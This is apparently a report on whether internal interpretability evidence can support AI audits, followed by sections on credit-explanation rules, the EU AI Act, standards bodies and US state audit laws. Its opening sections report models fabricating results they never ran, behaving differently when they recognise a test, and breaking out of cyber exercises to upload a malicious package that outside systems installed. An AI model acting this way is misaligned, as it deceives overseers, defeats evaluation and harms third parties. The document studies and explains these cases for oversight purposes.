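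Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the method in more detail. A *natural language autoencoder* turns the activation at one word into an English description. A version of Claude, acting as investigator, reads a transcript alongside these descriptions and looks for places where they differ from what the model wrote. Claude then sorts the findings into groups, and people review them.

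In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively in its "runs", although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". A reader could have discovered the fabrication from the transcript alone, but the descriptions also suggest that the model represented the report as false while writing it, which would make this more like a lie than a mistake.

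Another example would be harder to find by reading the conversation. The model gave sensible support over many simulated months to a user who had become dependent on it. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the descriptions referred to the conversation as a graded exercise. If the descriptions are right, the good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real user.

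Anthropic gives no error rates for these findings. The investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The findings show what the tool can find, but not how common any of it is in the model customers use.

The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, does include numbers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected this to a particular choice the model made.

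| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

One of cheema's complaints is that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results. The 43% also combines the model's awareness with any errors by the interpretability tools, the investigator and the judge. Running the same procedure on transcripts where the right score is known would help separate them.

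OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra includes behavioural evidence, such as a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Google DeepMind also publishes its evaluation results in safety reports and model cards, and involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

### The incident assessment of September 2026

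The most careful of these uses of internal evidence concerns a fault that nobody planted. In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

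In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, since they regularly called it a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation as too strong, because it had relied only on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. By then, researchers had tried several other kinds of evidence.

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. They also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, adding extra signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the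 exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Two internal tools gave less clear evidence for the same conclusion. One compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found that words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more prominent where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control). The other, the natural language autoencoder, gave a "this is real" signal for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model had explicitly mentioned a simulation. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool gives the same signal in an obviously simulated exercise.

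Anthropic called these results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" and warned that the autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented details. In 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the descriptions suggested rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic noted that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the autoencoder may only have been describing that text. Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and was less certain about the replays and the internal tools.

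Other developers could copy this way of stating uncertainty, which is more cautious than the word "indicate" in the June card. The replays and the comparison with separate copies, both behavioural experiments, provided most of the evidence that overturned the July explanation. The internal evidence made the new explanation somewhat more plausible.

Mythos 5 may also have had no single, stable belief for any tool to find, whereas Regnault could assume that an oil bath has only one temperature at a time. When Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems, the share of answers saying it might be rose to about 88%, fell almost to zero and later recovered to around 30%. The answers also varied with the wording of the question.

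Anthropic's pre-release audit had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, although the June card had mentioned recklessness and included internal evidence about it. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

### Whether a developer's own finding is an audit

The best argument for using internal evidence now is that models increasingly recognize behavioural tests. According to the evaluation group Apollo, quoted by the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra recognized tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". More tests of the same kind would not fix this, but internal readings might if they can show that a model has recognized a test even when it doesn't say so in its output. Sheshadri and colleagues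 also cite an auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which text alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

An internal finding also doesn't have to be very reliable if somebody follows it up. With the model that opposed AI regulation, the autoencoder only suggested a topic, and the agent confirmed the behaviour by asking the model about it. A false lead usually wastes only some of an auditor's time, but enough false leads can ruin an investigation, as the results of steering towards honesty show.

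The opposing argument is that an audit requires someone other than the builder. Anthropic trained the model, chose the transcripts, used Claude as the investigator and wrote the report. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect both the investigator and the model under investigation. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check its reading of the text, but they can't repeat the internal analysis without the model's activations. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks. Anthropic says the agreement includes access to transcripts and employees, but doesn't mention access to activations.

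Other outside work doesn't fill the gap. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, but it assessed the model's ability to do AI research and had only API access and information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how transparent and verifiable the developers' documents are, without testing the models. The UK AI Security Institute does test the models, and reported an incident of its own with Mythos 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the institute's testing in the latest system card, separate from the section on the model's internals.

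Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. A developer deciding what to test next can reasonably act on weak, unrepeated evidence, but reassuring the public requires stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments for its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, one of which is Anthropic's own alignment assessment. A clean result supports such a claim only if the audit would probably have found a fault. In AuditBench's hardest group, the average success rate across all tools, internal and behavioural, was 22.2%. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault and an audit with that success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8%, even if the audit never raises false alarms.

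Outsiders could check the internal tools without Anthropic publishing its model. Anthropic could give METR a mixed, unlabelled set of the autoencoder's descriptions, some from the Mythos 5 incident and some from an obviously simulated exercise. If METR's reviewers found "this is real" signals about equally often in both, the 19% would mean very little.

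## Credit law, the EU AI Act and audit laws: legal demands for explanation

METR can test Anthropic's internal tools only if Anthropic agrees to share their output. A law could require Anthropic to share it, and legislators in Europe and the United States now require several kinds of explanation and audit. They have mostly not specified how to check whether an explanation is correct. US lenders have had a legal duty to provide explanations since the 1970s, when the models they had to explain were much simpler.

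### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 so that people who were refused credit could learn why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

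The commentary was written with *scorecards* in mind, which award points for each factor and add them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The commentary accepts two averages, one for all applicants and one for those who only just passed. They can give different answers, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
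|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 32 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 30 | 33 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 15 |

Compared with all applicants, this person did worst on payment history, at 25 points below the average. Compared with those who just passed, the main reason was debt, at 18 points below. Neither answer is wrong, because they use different comparison groups. Regulators dealt with this definitional uncertainty by convention, allowing a lender to use either average or any other method that gives "substantially similar" results. The commentary doesn't define how similar the results must be.

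The method works well for scorecards because the score is a sum of points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so some lenders use attribution methods such as SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 100. Adding missed payments lowers the score to 80, adding high debt lowers it to 90, and adding both lowers it to 40. Missed payments lower the score by 20 points if they are added first, but by 50 if they are added after high debt, because the score then falls from 90 to 40. SHAP averages the two and attributes 35 points of the drop to missed payments. The same calculation attributes 25 points to high debt, so together they account for the full drop of 60.

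With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the answer. When they "remove" a factor, they also have to replace its value, often with one from another applicant. This can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Nobody has checked that the model gives sensible scores for such applicants, yet those scores affect the explanation of a real refusal.

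### Tests of the explanation tools

In 2022, FinRegLab, a non-profit research organization, and researchers at Stanford tested tools of this kind from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models of varying complexity. In one check, they changed the features that a tool had named and measured how far the model's prediction moved. Some tools reliably found features that drove a refusal, even in complex models. But no tool was best at everything, and different tools often named different reasons for the same applicant.

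Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found similar disagreement that year when they compared six attribution methods on several datasets, including German loan records. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into the problem in their own work and tended to settle it with rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. A person's number of missed payments and the time since the last one usually go together, so one tool may attribute the refusal to the first and another to the second. The applicant would learn roughly what went wrong from either reason. The disagreement is more serious if one tool attributes the refusal to missed payments and another to debt, because an applicant who pays off a debt in response to the letter may be refused again.

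These tests assumed that the lender wanted the right answer. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a lender that didn't could hide discrimination. They built a classifier that discriminated on real people's data but switched to a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. Attribution programs run the model on data for many artificial people, so they mostly measured the harmless rule and often reported that the sensitive characteristic was unimportant.

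Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a dishonest company can choose an explanation it likes without tampering with its model. The company picks the attribution method, its settings and the group of people used for comparison. Several choices are usually defensible, and there is no known true explanation to compare them with. An outsider who sees only the chosen explanation can't tell whether the company tried others. An outsider with enough access to the model and data to check the explanation would do better to test the model for discrimination directly.

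This argument is convincing when the explanation is meant to prove that the lender behaved well, but it matters less when the applicant uses the letter to find a mistake in the data. An applicant who is told the reason was missed payments, but has never missed one, can ask to have the credit file corrected without knowing which attribution method the lender used. Regulation B serves this purpose reasonably well even if the ranking of the reasons is uncertain.

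Guidance on checking the model itself comes mainly from bank supervisors. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and have people who had not built it challenge it. Federal bank regulators revised the guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI from it. A bank that sorts loan applications with a language model therefore probably lacks the official validation guidance it would have for a scorecard, but it still has to give applicants reasons for its decisions.

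### What the AI Act asks a company to explain

The EU AI Act classifies systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Annex IV lists what the supplier must put in the system's technical documentation. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) requires the supplier to assess the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by the organization that uses the system.

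"Parameters" has two possible readings here, and they call for quite different analyses. Engineers generally use the word for a model's weights, and nobody can state the relevance of each of several billion weights. A lawyer might take it to mean the factors in a decision, such as income and debt, and then an attribution method could supply an answer. One way to judge a claim about circuits in such a file is Mahale's filability test, which checks whether enough defensible analyses lead to the same statement, but the Act does not require it.

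Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. For a loan, the bank might explain that the model recommended refusal because of missed payments and that an employee reviewed the recommendation. Part of that explanation, such as the employee's review, concerns the bank's procedure and needs no analysis of the model.

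The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled on a similar right in data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually been applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough. A company can find out how far the result would have changed by altering the data and running the model again.

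For systems that need an outside assessment, the Act lets the assessor examine the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only after other reasonable means have failed. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require such an assessment. Suppliers of the rest assess themselves, so most credit models do not go through an outside assessment. The explanation in a credit model's file will therefore usually come from a company with an interest in its conclusions, the situation Bordt and colleagues warned about.

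### The presumption of conformity

Annex IV doesn't specify how a company should work out a model's logic. EU product law normally leaves such details to *harmonised standards*, which recognized standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have the burden of proving that the company does not comply. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they must show that they meet the requirements.

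This presumption would make a mistaken standard for interpretability more harmful. Suppose a standard told companies to find circuits with one particular program and set of options. A company that complied could be presumed to have documented its model properly, even if another program gave a different explanation. The authority would have to prove the explanation wrong without a known right answer to compare it with. Companies would also build their software around the approved program, which would make it harder to replace.

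The EU's problem so far has been the lack of standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, while acknowledging that the subjects were "technically complex and novel". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed that deadline too.

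Legislators postponed the legal duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delayed standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
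| Safety components and products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed duties include the Annex IV file. Article 86 is in another part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

A credit model could be exempt from the duties for longer if its supplier puts it on the market before the date. Later copies need not comply unless the design changes significantly. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason to release a model early and avoid changing it significantly.

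The delay left companies preparing for duties without knowing what would satisfy them, and people refused loans will wait another 16 months for the protections. But circuit diagrams filed in a hurry in 2026 would have done little for those people. The missing standards also covered much more settled matters, such as keeping logs, for which the wait is harder to justify.

### The standards published so far

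The Official Journal now lists one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management at organizations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions of the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, don't match the Act's.

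Quality management can make sure that a company's staff follow a written procedure, keep records and correct mistakes, which would help an auditor reconstruct how they produced an explanation. It can't establish that the explanation is right, just as uniform procedures for federal polygraph examiners didn't establish that their results were accurate.

The other standards were still in development in October. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, but it does not name interpretability or any method for it. It asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The standards must also reflect the state of the art, defined by "relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Circuit-finding would have trouble meeting that definition at present. An inspector could verify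 that a company had run a certain program, but the findings on whether that program gives the right circuit are far from consolidated.

The draft on human oversight comes closest to the subject. The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a clause titled "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". The clause is about a page long, and its two subheadings concern support and training material for the people who oversee the system. Neither subheading mentions an interpretability method. Another clause covers testing for *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. A company could test for this by giving its staff some wrong recommendations and counting how many they accept, which requires no theory of what happens inside the model.

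StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a separate draft on transparency that contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The draft's stated scope covers all sectors and does not mention a method either.

Outsiders have found it hard to follow this work. DIN opened the human-oversight draft to public comment until 7 October 2026, but charged €105.20 or more for the English text, much as ISO had charged for the OSI standards. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the AI standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A researcher who knows that an interpretability method fails can warn the committee only if they can read the draft.

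### General-purpose models and the ISO specification

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Signing the code can help a developer show how it complies, but doesn't give it a legal presumption of conformity.

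Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should evaluate them rigorously and in ways that others could reproduce. The methods listed include question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations and models trained to have a known fault, similar to those in AuditBench. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its internals. The code's list of possible safety measures includes emerging techniques for making a model's written reasoning more transparent. None of these provisions requires a developer to explain a model through its circuits or features. A developer could use a probe as evidence, but would have to justify it.

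ISO lists TS 6254, a joint document with its partner IEC, as published under a title that begins "Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability". "TS" stands for Technical Specification, one of ISO's lighter types of document. TS 6254 describes approaches that can meet different people's needs for explanation and gives guidance on when each applies. According to a reseller's summary, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025*, it also covers technical constraints and how to present and evaluate explanations.

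A document like this helps a buyer and a supplier discuss what sort of explanation they want. But two suppliers could both follow it, choose different methods and give conflicting accounts of the same model. The EU has not cited it as a harmonised standard, so a supplier who follows it gets no presumption of conformity. This modest status seems right, given how much the results of circuit and feature methods still conflict.

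### Audit laws in three US states

American states have focused on who should check the developer. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes four laws from 2026. The Coalition is an advocacy group that helped legislators in all three states, so it is well informed but not neutral.

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to have an independent audit every year |
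| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone else from offering audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission recommend how to license auditors |

The Illinois law goes furthest. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing audit results, and it requires developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to the Coalition, the audit checks whether a company follows its safety procedures and the law. This may require access to the company's internal systems, such as its records and staff, but the Coalition mentions no duty to provide or analyse a model's activations.

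The Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's books. Its example, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after approving Enron's books. The threat of ruin did not prevent that bad audit, though it may have made other firms more careful. Accountants also share detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt. An AI auditor who had to approve a claim about circuits would have no such rules, and registering the auditor would not create them. PCAST likewise said that certifying forensic examiners could not replace measured error rates.

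California's working groups could help by asking for error rates. For example, they could require an auditor who relies on a deception probe to report how often it misses planted faults and how often it wrongly flags sound models, without requiring any particular probe.

### Interpretability as the basis of audits

Some researchers want audits to depend much more on model internals. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes interpretability as the technical basis for audits, certification, insurance and purchasing rules. Its best argument is that training a model on human ratings improves its outputs without showing how it produces them. A model could give acceptable answers for bad reasons, then behave differently in a situation nobody tested. An auditor who understood the mechanism might predict this.

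Under this proposal, developers would build models for inspection from the start. Such a model would have separate modules, with few components that represent several concepts at once, and keep a permanent log linking each decision to the circuits behind it. A regulator could then trace a loan refusal to its cause, and an insurer could examine how robust the safety-related circuits are before setting a price. Levels of access would differ, so a company would not have to publish its trade secrets.

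The proposal depends on research that has not yet succeeded. A log that links decisions to circuits is useful only if the circuits are right, and Sengupta and colleagues cite the work of Méloux and colleagues on why several explanations may fit equally well. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny, and list the lack of standard benchmarks as a weakness for audits. They accept that designing for inspection may make a model less capable, though they hope this can be avoided. They report no trial in which an insurer or certifier used such evidence. The idea is attractive as a plan for designing future models, but it gives regulators little to require of current ones.

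*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, agrees that testing behaviour cannot guarantee safety and sets out eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals. In the bank's case, lending experts would first define the property to be checked, such as "postcode plays no part in refusals". Technical auditors would then find the relevant circuits and validate them. They would explain the result in terms the lending experts understand and estimate how much of the model's behaviour it covers. If they corrected a fault, they would check that the correction lasted and did no damage elsewhere.

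According to the paper, current methods fail two of these requirements. They cannot yet find circuits automatically in very large models, or translate circuits faithfully into a specialist's concepts and state how much the translation covers. The second failure is especially important for law. An explanation that accounts for 60% of credit refusals might be useful to an engineer, but a bank that left out that figure would mislead a regulator, since the applicant's postcode might matter in the other 40%.

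Validation may also belong on the list of failures. In Mahale's study, the choice of metric for judging a circuit changed the explanation more than any other setting, and a coverage figure would depend on a similar choice. A list like this still helps because it divides an audit into steps that researchers can test one at a time. The roadmap for redefining the SI second works in a similar way.

### Boards that keep revising the rules

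Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards are the wrong goal. They call the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent rules that soon go out of date. An audit rule written for the original ChatGPT, for example, would have missed several later developments. Within about a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and generate images. Early in 2023, programmers also found ways to make text models carry out long tasks by themselves, which earlier audits had not considered.

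They propose a permanent board that would keep developing audit methods, as accounting boards do. It would examine how a company collects data, trains its models and handles safety concerns, as well as the finished model. People affected by AI would take part alongside developers and auditors.

There is a strong case for revising standards in interpretability, where many researchers changed their minds about neurons within a single year, but frequent changes make results hard to compare. If a board replaced its recommended probe every six months, a regulator could not tell whether a model had become more honest or the new probe was less sensitive. The Bureau of Standards left a small error in the ohm uncorrected partly to avoid this kind of problem. A board could reduce this problem by running the old and new methods on the same saved models before each change, as chemists did with HbA1c.

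The board would also need some independence from the large AI companies. Manheim and colleagues mention the danger that industry will capture a regulator, and few people outside those companies have worked on the internals of the newest models. A board that depended on the companies for its experts could revise its rules often and still make them too easy to meet.

### Rules on outcomes alone

A regulator could also set rules for what a model does, without examining its internals. The bank's supervisor could take 10,000 real applications, change only the postcode and count how many decisions change. If none do, the true rate of such changes is very likely below 3 in 10,000 for applications of that kind. Two laboratories would get the same count from the same model, and no company could pass by choosing a flattering explanation. The rule would still make sense if the bank replaced its language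 model with a scorecard.

The rule has to name the right outcome. A model could ignore the postcode and still infer the neighbourhood from an applicant's employer or bank branch. The supervisor would therefore also have to compare refusal rates for similar applicants from different areas, and somebody would have to decide what "similar" means. People can disagree about how to measure similarity, but lawyers and statisticians have long experience with such disputes.

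For ordinary lending, this approach is better supported than basing audits on circuits. Refusals are common, so errors show up in the statistics, and fairness between groups concerns outcomes. Applicants still need a letter explaining a refusal, because they may need the reason to correct a wrong record.

Outcome rules are much weaker for the catastrophic risks that concerned Illinois. A regulator can count unfair refusals every month, but it can't wait for catastrophes to happen, so it has to rely on tests beforehand. Models such as GPT-6 Astra often recognize those tests, so a law that counted only the results could pass a model that behaves safely just when it is being tested. Auditors therefore have reason to look at internal evidence for these risks, though so far it can do little more than suggest where to investigate next.
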